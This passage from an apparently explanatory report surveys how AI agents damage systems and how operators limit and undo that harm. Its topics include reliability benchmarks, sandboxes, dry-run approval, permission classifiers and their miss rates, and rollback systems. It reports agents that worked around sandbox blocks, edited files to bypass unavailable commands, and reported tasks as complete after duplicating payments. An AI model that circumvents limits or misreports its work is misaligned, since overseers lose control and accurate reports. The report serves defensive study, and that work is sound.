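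The number of known failures is unreliable too. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, but a company that restores a backup has no reason to publicise the mistake. Some damage attributed to agents may have had another cause, as TV4 maintains. Someone compiling incidents can also count the same one twice if articles about it give different details.

Incidents also don't show which models are most dangerous. Claude models were involved in most of the cases above, but that could just be because many developers give Claude access to their systems.

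### Fifteen models, five runs per task

To calculate how often agents do damage, researchers need tests with a known number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, files and code. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. They excluded the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

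Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults. After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the log for broken rules. The researchers used the results to calculate twelve measures from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Property | Measure | Calculation |
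|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
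| | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity in runs where it did |

Outcome consistency can distinguish agents with the same success rate. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second agent fails some runs of every task. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, because the measure does not reward success.

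All the models scored low on outcome consistency. Agents tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order, and the resources they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the 24 months, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. The researchers used only one harness per benchmark, so another harness might give different results.

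### What the injected faults tested

During the fault tests, the harness triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network failures 15%. The other 10% were truncated, malformed or empty results. Most models kept nearly all their normal accuracy.

This was a mild test. According to the published pseudocode, the harness itself retried each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of all calls that returned a fault to the agent was therefore

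0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run of 20 calls, the agent would have had a 35% chance of encountering any fault at all.

Nine in ten of the faults also produced an explicit error. In the browser tests by Yin and colleagues, where some faults were forged confirmations, pass rates fell by 23 percentage points. Agents may therefore cope well with visible errors and still miss silent ones. In the July and September deletions, no error message seems to have stopped the agent.

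Agents had more trouble with rewording. GPT-4o rewrote each task the way a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. Many models became less accurate, some much more than others.

### Calibration improved more than discrimination

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. So an operator can estimate better than before how many of 100 GAIA runs will fail, but can't predict any better which ones.

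Higher accuracy could explain much of this, since a rising success rate moves closer to confidence that was always high. The predictability score can also rise with accuracy alone, because it uses only the Brier measure. An agent that always states its true overall success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, although in both cases it states the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails.

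Faulty answer keys can also make calibration look worse than it is, because an agent appears overconfident when the key marks its correct solution as wrong. Restricting τ-bench to the 26 verified tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, mainly through better calibration.

The discrimination results are less certain. An agent that fails one in six airline tasks fails only about four, which leaves few failures to compare with the successes. The published AUROC formula also gives no credit for ties, while the usual definition gives half credit. If the researchers' code does the same, an agent that rates most of its runs at 95 would score below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though its confidence ratings are not misleading.

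### How an average hides a disaster

The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents on τ-bench made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks, or let customers persuade them to break company policy.

The language model that judged the logs rated each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a run contained several violations, only the worst counted. The safety score is

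safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity given violation]

where P is the probability that a run contains a violation and E is the average severity of the runs that do.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules least often, and most violations were of low or medium severity.

Suppose one agent commits a violation of severity 1 in 1% of its runs, and another commits one of severity 0.25 in 4%.

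| | Violations in 10,000 runs | Compliance | Harm measure | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 |
| Common and minor | 400 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 |

The two agents have identical safety scores because the weights treat one severe violation as equal to four minor ones. If a minor violation costs $50 to correct and a severe one costs $50,000, the first agent's 100 severe violations in 10,000 runs cause $5 million of damage, while the second agent's 400 minor violations cause $20,000. The separate compliance and harm measures show this difference, so the combined score should never appear without them.

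More realistic weights would correct the expected cost, but that is an average, so it would not show whether the operator could survive the worst case. A small company might survive hundreds of wrong refunds but go out of business after one deleted database.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score for a similar reason. A drop in safety from 0.999 to 0.99 means ten times as much harm, but if safety were one of four equal parts of the score, it would lower the total by only about 0.002. They recommend treating safety as a separate constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset any fall in it.

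Small tests can also miss rare disasters. If an agent did something disastrous in 1% of runs, and runs were independent, there would be a 27% chance (0.99¹³⁰) that five runs of each of 26 tasks, or 130 runs in total, would include no disasters. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the real chance is probably higher. To show with 95% confidence that disasters happen in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent runs without one.

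The safety scores also depend on the language model that judged the logs, and such judges can miss violations. For now, tests like this one are better at measuring frequent minor harm than at estimating the rate of rare, serious harm, such as an agent deleting a database.

### Changes to files outside the task

A more common kind of damage is the collateral edit, in which an agent changes something unrelated to its task. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured such edits on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. The tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars and messages, and each workspace contains 15 to 20 distracting files, such as old versions and files with similar names.

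An agent passes a task if its output meets every requirement. A separate check fails the agent if even one byte has changed in any existing file that the task did not involve. The researchers ran nine models once on each task. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Passed the task | Left other files unchanged | Did both | Share of passes with a collateral edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
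| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 82.5% | 49.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 81.3% | 48.8% | 19% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 58.5% | 80.5% | 48.0% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 73.9% | 38.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.3% | 66.0% | 34.6% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.9% | 58.7% | 24.1% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 49.6% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.5% | 48.0% | 11.6% | 51% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5% | 50.2% | 10.8% | 50% |

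In 10 to 17 percent of all tasks, depending on the model, the agent passed but also changed other files. This share is similar for strong and weak models only because weak models pass fewer tasks. Among the tasks they passed, the best model changed other files in about one in six, and the three weakest did so in half.

Agents are about as likely to leave other files alone when they pass the task as when they fail it. If the two outcomes were unrelated, Gemini 3.1 Pro would achieve both in 0.593 × 0.825 = 48.9% of tasks, and it actually does so in 49.2%. The same calculation comes within 1.5 percentage points of the actual figure for all nine models. A user who checks that the requested spreadsheet is correct therefore learns very little about whether the agent changed other files in the folder.

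The tasks were short, with reference solutions of two to five steps. Even the best model's rate of doing both fell from 60.6% on the shortest tasks to 35.1% on the longest. The gap between the pass rate and the rate of doing both was larger for tasks that used messages or the command line than for calendar and document tasks.

Ranaldi and colleagues did not measure how serious the edits were. Resaving an unrelated document with no visible change counts the same as deleting it, while damage inside a file the task did involve counts only if one of the task's tests detects it. The general instructions may also have made agents less careful. They included a direction to "prefer acting over inspecting" once agents had the information they needed, but none to leave other files alone.

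## How can harm be limited before an action is taken?

A rule that makes an agent stop when it is unsure gives no protection when the agent is sure and wrong. Operators therefore also need limits that hold whatever the agent believes. For any one kind of mistake,

expected harm = chance of a wrong attempt × chance that it goes through × size of the damage

Better calibration and stopping rules reduce the chance of a wrong attempt. Permissions, dry runs and caps reduce the other two factors, and they work the same way however confident the agent is.

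Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. They also recommend turning operating procedures into permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive. This advice comes from established engineering practice, not agent experiments. The same is largely true of expiring credentials, separate production systems, staged release, caps and automatic halts. Researchers have, however, tested isolation, dry runs and approval systems directly on agents.

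Written instructions are not limits in this sense. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents on a mock service, with and without a one-page file of rules and with and without a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, twice with the rules file and three times without it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 60 runs with a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary four times. A script error kept most of the rules-file runs behind the gate, so the study can't show whether the file changes behaviour. The file did lower one agent's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent followed a general rule that conflicted with the task.

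### Credentials and separate systems

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea of setting permissions for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies assigned permissions by job role instead, because they could not issue each person new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions it needs when assigning the task. This limits harm because an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, whatever its reasoning.

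Default credentials are often much broader than this. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Restricting the tools only partly solves this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists limits on a tool's arguments, the data it returns and the authority an agent passes to a subagent. For example, a refund tool that accepts only the current customer's order and amounts up to $100 prevents mistakes that a general permission to issue refunds would allow.

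Expiry matters because an agent may need a permission only briefly. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that copies a timeout setting from one source file to another. Once it has finished with the original file, it no longer needs permission to use it. The paper's system, PORTICO, withdraws such permissions as each part of a task ends. The file's name stays in the agent's context, but the agent cannot use the file without a new grant.

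Narrow permissions can block actions the task requires if the estimate of what it needs is too narrow. Someone also has to issue and renew the credentials.

Separating test systems from production prevents a command meant for a test copy from reaching live data. The two need separate credentials as well as separate names. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment but found a token that also worked on production. Operators have to pay for a second system and keep it similar to production, and a change that works on a small test copy may still fail on the live system.

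### Isolated workspaces

An isolated workspace, such as a container, limits which files an agent can change and which sites it can connect to. This prevents damage outside those limits, but the agent can still make mistakes within them.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what such limits cost. Twelve coding agents attempted 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three policies. The strictest allowed connections to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. It lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the results were:

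| Outcome | No limits | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The extra failures almost never came from agents stopping early. In two tasks examined more closely, agents that met a block nearly always built a workaround, such as compiling their tools from source. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so telling them might save some of this effort.

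An operator can predict much of the loss in task success by replaying known solutions under the planned limits to see which still work. Under the strictest policy, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, and from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a different solution. The study did not measure how much harm the limits prevent.

### Dry runs

The text of a command may not reveal what it does. `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but the project's own configuration decides what "clean" deletes, and that could include the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called CAPER that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

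1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, attempted connections and reads of sensitive data.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result, so the command runs only once. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

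The researchers tested CAPER on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark and on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of the 102 had a matching task with a harmless tool, so blocking the matching task was always a mistake.

| System | Harm, SABER | Harm, hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's automatic approval | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
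| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These are not rates for ordinary work. The tasks are traps, and 275 of the SABER tasks contain planted instructions.

Running the command mainly reduced false alarms. When the same model only predicted the effects from the code, the harm rate on the hidden-damage tasks was 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, plus about half a second for the sandbox. With approval, agents safely finished 48.6% of SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% without it.

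A dry run like this cannot test the effect of sending an email or making a payment, because that effect happens outside the container. It also shows only one execution, and a command that depends on the time or on live data may behave differently later.

### Staging, caps and automatic halts

With staging, the agent queues actions that affect the outside world, such as emails, bookings and payments, and the harness releases them together after a check. This prevents some tasks from being left half-finished. For example, an agent that had to cancel one flight and book another could hold back the cancellation until it had found a suitable seat. However, prices can change and seats can sell out during the delay, and later steps cannot use replies to messages that are still in the queue.

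Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which holds file changes in a staging area and shows the agent a summary after each command. On the hidden-damage tasks, the harm rate fell to 35.3%, still more than four times CAPER's. In 36 of the 102 runs the agent never reversed anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. YoloFS is designed for a person to review the changes before they become final, so these figures mostly reflect the weakness of leaving that review to the agent. On SABER, YoloFS did not reduce harm (21.2%), partly because staging files does not hold back data sent over a network.

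If a release breaks off halfway, a retry may send everything twice. An idempotency key prevents this by labelling each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, putting a key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Caps limit the size of a mistake. If an agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day of at most $100 each, wrong refunds cannot cost more than $2,000 a day, however confident the agent is. A cap on rate gives people time to notice a mistake. At ten deletions a second, the agent that deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds would have needed 80 minutes. But caps have to limit how much is lost, not how many commands are run, since the PocketOS agent deleted a whole volume with one command. Caps also interrupt legitimate large jobs until someone raises the limit.

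Automatic halts stop a run after repeated trouble. Claude Code's automatic approval mode, for example, returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Such a rule seldom interrupts sound work if false blocks are rare. Anthropic reports one false block per 250 actions for this mode, and at that rate an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks. Halts don't prevent a single destructive action from succeeding, and they can leave work half done. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged from the logs that rules for stalled runs would have applied to 40% of the failures it studied.

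### Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

An operator could apply stricter limits to actions that are harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on outside state | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
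| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

An action is R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipients may already have read it. Any action the system does not recognise is also R4. The classes do not measure severity, so an R2 action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

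Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The disagreement was greatest, and matters most, among the 31 tools drafted as R1. The review left one in that class and moved the other 30 into classes that require approval.

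The software applied its rules as written in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks do not show whether the classes are right. The researchers also replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before every write. The classes may help an operator explain a policy, but they did not reduce interruptions in this test.

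The right class for an action can depend on context. The draft puts making a git commit in R1 because a standard command undoes it. When the researchers tried this in the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. After closing a browser tab, they recovered text from a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and lost unsaved text from a rich editor in all three. An operator can also change the class. Overwriting a private file moves to R1 if the system first confirms that it has saved a copy, and returns to its original class if saving the copy fails.

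### Judging each action as it comes

Permission prompts leave the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

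Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of single actions. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, but the difference suggests that users review a few large requests for approval more carefully than many small ones.

Automatic approval replaces the user with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness always allows reading, and allows edits to files inside the project without a check. The classifier judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. Its error rate depends heavily on the test:

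| Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – |
| Real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ambiguous operations tasks, actions the classifier judged | 70% | 32% |
| The same tasks, all actions that changed something | 81% | – |

The 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who deliberately left the target, scope or risk of each task unclear. They attribute the gap to this different workload and do not dispute Anthropic's figure. This fits Anthropic's own account of the misses, in which the classifier usually recognised the danger but took a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to it.

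The classifier did far better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands, but it is weakest when the agent has misunderstood what the user meant, which is where honest mistakes are likely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Limiting a whole class of actions in advance avoids these errors of judgement. If a classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, it has only a 16% chance of stopping ten in a row (0.83¹⁰), while withholding a credential stops every attempt that requires it. But the same limit also blocks deletions the user wants.

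Advance limits also fail when they block one tool but leave another way to get the same effect. In Ji, Li and colleagues' test, 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the harness allows as a class. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files instead. A limit on the thing that needs protection, such as the production database, is safer than a limit on one command that can damage it. Operators can then use advance limits to prevent losses they could not bear and case-by-case approval for other actions.

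### Task contracts

A task contract collects these limits before the agent starts. The four-part specification by Wang and colleagues can serve as one if the harness enforces it. The harness then treats the authorised actions as permissions and the budget as caps, checks before release that the required conditions still hold, and tests the final state to determine whether the task is complete.

The agent must not be able to rewrite the contract, because an agent that is confidently wrong would change it to allow its own mistake. It can still ask for more permissions. PORTICO turns a contract into starting permissions, rules for granting and withdrawing others, and prohibitions that always apply.

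Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that contracts would have reached 67% of the 95 failed runs, more than any other control except an independent judge. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the agents, and agents touched a shared or outside system in almost none of those runs, so the figure is weak evidence that contracts prevent damage. Contracts also take effort to write, and they block sensible actions that nobody foresaw. If a contract describes the task wrongly, the harness will still enforce it.

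### A database migration from permissions to release

Suppose a shop wants to split the name column in its database of 40,000 customers into first names and surnames. The shop's `make migrate` command has a fault, taken from one of Wu and colleagues' tests, that makes it delete three tables as well.

The contract allows the agent to edit the migration code and run it on a copy of the database. The agent must keep all existing tables and rows. The task is complete when every customer has the new fields and the shop's software passes its tests. The agent may use at most three hours and one release.

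The agent receives a credential that works only on the copy and expires after three hours. A separate release program, which the agent cannot edit, holds the production credential. If the agent mistakes production for the copy, its command fails.

The agent then runs `make migrate` in an isolated workspace. In Wu and colleagues' test, CAPER blocked the command because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Catching the fault this way was partly luck, since deleting tables often leaves such a file the same size, and this one shrank because the tool also compacted it. The shop's check compares the tables and row counts directly, so it would find the fault whether or not the file shrank. The harness restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In the test, the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

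The agent submits the script and a summary of its effects for release. A person reviews them once instead of answering dozens of prompts. The release program confirms that there is a backup, then runs exactly that script, with a key that prevents a second run. It cancels the change if a table disappears or more than 41,000 rows change, a limit that allows for customers added since the copy was made. No emails about the change go out until the completion test has passed on the live database.

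The shop keeps the old name column for now, because deleting it would be much harder to reverse than adding two new ones. It leaves the deletion for a later release with its own approval.

An agent that confidently splits "María del Carmen Ruiz" in the wrong place would pass all these checks, because none of them tests whether the names are right. The mistake would reach production, but it would affect only the two new columns and could be corrected from the original names, which would still be there.

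## What can be undone after an agent's mistake?

Many mistakes are harder to correct than a wrongly split name, because they either leave nothing to restore from or spread to systems the agent's operator does not control.

Suppose a customer asks for a hotel room on 21 June and a booking agent misreads the date as 12 June. The agent reserves the room, adds the trip to the company's shared calendar, charges the customer's card $300, and emails a confirmation to the customer and to the host they are visiting. While writing its closing report, it rereads the request and sees the error. By then the wrong date is in three kinds of place, and each needs a different repair:

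| Where the mistake is | In the example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory and plan | The wrong date in its context | Restore an earlier snapshot, or correct the context |
| The environment the operator controls | The calendar entry | Restore a snapshot, or reverse the change from a log |
| Outside services and people | The reservation, the charge and the emails | Take new actions that offset the old ones |

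### Snapshots, logs and compensating actions

Restoring a snapshot discards every change made since it was saved. That works well in a folder that only the agent uses, but restoring a shared calendar to its state an hour ago would also delete appointments that colleagues have added since. A transaction log avoids this by recording each change along with the value it replaced, so the operator can reverse one bad change and leave the others alone. Databases write the log entry before they make the change, so after a crash the log shows which changes were incomplete.

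Neither method reaches the hotel, the card company or somebody's inbox. There, the agent needs compensating actions, an idea that comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to run a long transaction without locking records until the end. They split the transaction into steps that take effect immediately, T₁ to Tₙ, and gave each step a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If the transaction fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

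T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the booking, the agent reserved the room, charged for it and sent the emails, so it would send a correction, refund the charge and cancel the room, in that order. These actions don't erase the mistake's effects, because the refund may take days, the hotel may keep a fee, and the host may already have rearranged their week. A compensating action can also fail, as Wang and colleagues point out. If the hotel refuses to cancel, the company will have refunded a room it still has to pay for. Checking the date just before sending the emails would have left only the reservation and the charge to offset.

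To compensate, the agent needs the reservation number, the reference for the charge and the list of recipients, so the harness has to save these when the agent acts. Planarian, a system that Wang and colleagues describe, stores a compensating action with each remote change and runs the stored actions during a rollback.

### Why restoring only the agent can repeat the harm

Suppose instead that the harness crashes just after the charge and restores the agent from a snapshot taken just before it. The agent's context no longer mentions the charge, so the agent requests it again. A conventional program would send exactly the same request, and the payment service could recognise the duplicate by its idempotency key. A language model writes the request afresh, and might change the description from "Hotel deposit, 12 June" to "Deposit for hotel on June 12". If the harness computes the key from the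 request's contents, the new wording produces a new key, and the service charges the card again. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026), a benchmark of recovery from faults, computes keys from the task, the tool and its arguments, on the assumption that two identical calls within a task are the same action. Such keys stop exact repeats but miss reworded ones, and they would block the second of two identical purchases even if the user wanted both. A key tied to the purpose of the payment, such as "deposit for booking 4417", avoids both problems. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes how the payment company Stripe handles keys. A request that repeats both the key and the details gets the original result, while one that repeats the key with different details gets an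 error. A reworded request under the old key would therefore fail without charging the card.

The harness can reuse a key only if its record of the first charge survives the restore. It therefore needs a record of committed effects, kept outside the snapshot:

1. Before each outside request, the harness records the purpose, the key and the details.
2. When the service replies, the harness adds the reply.
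3. After a restore, the harness compares each new request with the record. If the effect has already happened, it returns the saved reply and does not contact the service.
4. If a recorded request has no reply, the harness sends it again with the same key.
5. If the agent now wants something different, such as a room on 21 June, the harness shows it the earlier charge so that it can arrange a refund.

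Without the last step, an agent restored to the moment before the booking would correctly book 21 June but leave the customer paying for both rooms. ACRFence, another system that Wang and colleagues describe, keeps such a log and either returns the recorded result or starts an explicitly new branch. ACRFence depends on someone having identified which effects are irreversible.

### Checking before trying again

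Even without a restore, agents create duplicates when a request gets no reply. Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work, and counted duplicates from a ledger of every effect. When the service had carried out the request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the effect in 0.5% of runs. They duplicated the effect in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way as they checked.

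Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. After a timeout, the first request may be lost or still in transit, and until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually resend a lost request. Because it can't tell the two cases apart, it will also resend a request that is only slow, and if the delay is long enough, the effect happens twice.

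In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking got every effect to happen exactly once in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them automatically, the success rate rose to 94% and the average run took 1.5 minutes. No retry that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts sent without a key and from two retries in which the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

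Giving agents a way to look up past requests could make duplication more likely. The strongest models asked a person in 87% of the affected runs and duplicated the effect in 13% when a service had no lookup. With a lookup, they trusted what they saw and duplicated the effect in about 30%. Agents were not measurably more careful with effects they could not reverse, such as emails. Across all models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect, so an operator who read only the reports would rarely have known to arrange a refund.

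### Changes that stop halfway

A low recovery score may only mean that the agent could not do the task. To rule this out, Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and measured recovery only among pairs in which the normal run succeeded. A recovery counted if the task ended correctly with no effect duplicated or missing. In the main test, on 12 workflows, two small Llama models succeeded in 84% of normal runs. When the reply to a completed request went missing, they recovered in 47% of the pairs in which the normal run had succeeded.

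The researchers then varied the moment of the fault on four of the workflows, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2:

| Recovery method | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Change complete, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat with a key, where the service accepts one | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the state, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

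If nothing has changed yet, repeating the call is safe and no method has an advantage. A change that stops halfway is much harder to recover from, because what the first attempt leaves behind obstructs the second. The 26% comes entirely from one of four workflows, in which the check showed that a new cloud service already existed, so the agent could go on to the next step. In another, the first attempt had left a lock file that blocked the version-control program, and the method had no way to remove it. In a third, the check could not detect a partly uploaded file. To recover, an agent must therefore be able to both detect the half-finished state and repair it.

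Recovery from lost replies depended most on the services. When the researchers made every service in all 12 workflows recognise repeated keys, the two newer models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%.

### Two ways to choose a restore point

For files and other local state, two recent systems let an agent return to an earlier point in its run. The first, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), lets the agent choose when to go back and to which point. The system takes a snapshot of the agent's context and working folder at each decision the model makes. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it requests a list of up to 80 earlier points, picks one, and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. The harness restores the context and the files together and adds the note, along with any from earlier rewinds. It takes the steps before the restore point from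 a log instead of running them again.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues have a separate reviewer decide whether to roll back. The agent can request a review, but there is also one every four to eight steps, or sooner if the last one found signs of trouble. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, a selector looks for the stretch of the run where the fault probably began, then picks the latest point in that stretch at which the fault is absent, to keep as much good work as possible. The agent, reviewer and selector all use the same underlying model.

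Zhuang and colleagues tested their system on 82 engineering assignments with 5 to 12 requirements each. After every submission, a checker identified the first unmet requirement, and a run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62% | 34% |
| Continue, with a monitor that blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34% | 36% |
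| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78% | 43% |
| Rewind to a chosen point, with notes | 88% | 51% |

One assignment shows how rewinding helps. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. The repairs went well in all three kinds of run. In the continued run, the agent then started a script in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files, and it could only make new broken files with different contents. Restarting brought back the originals but threw away the repairs, and none of 26 attempts met every requirement. The rewinding agent made the same mistake, but it returned to the moment just before it and kept both the repairs and the original files.

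The researchers designed these assignments around operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, which favours a system that can undo them. On 89 command-line tasks from another benchmark, the agent solved 83% when rewinding and 79% when continuing, a difference of four tasks. The checker also told the agent whenever it failed, so these results do not show that an agent would rewind at the right moment without that help. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens, and the paper gives no cost figures.

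Yu and colleagues tested their system on household tasks in ALFWorld, simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld, and web and file tasks in GAIA. It raised average success by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points over an ordinary agent, depending on the model. On ScienceWorld with the older model DeepSeek-V3, it used about seven reviews, one rollback and ten extra model calls per task. Letting only the agent trigger reviews cut the extra calls to six and kept most of the gain in success. But frequent rollback can lower success. An earlier method that rolled back about three times per task on ScienceWorld cut DeepSeek-V3's average success from 63% to 48%.

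Neither system can reverse a payment or recall an email. If an agent rewinds to a point before a charge, it can learn only from its own note that the customer has already paid.

### Keeping the lesson

To find out which parts of rewinding matter, Zhuang and colleagues removed them one at a time, again with GPT-5.4:

| Version | Success |
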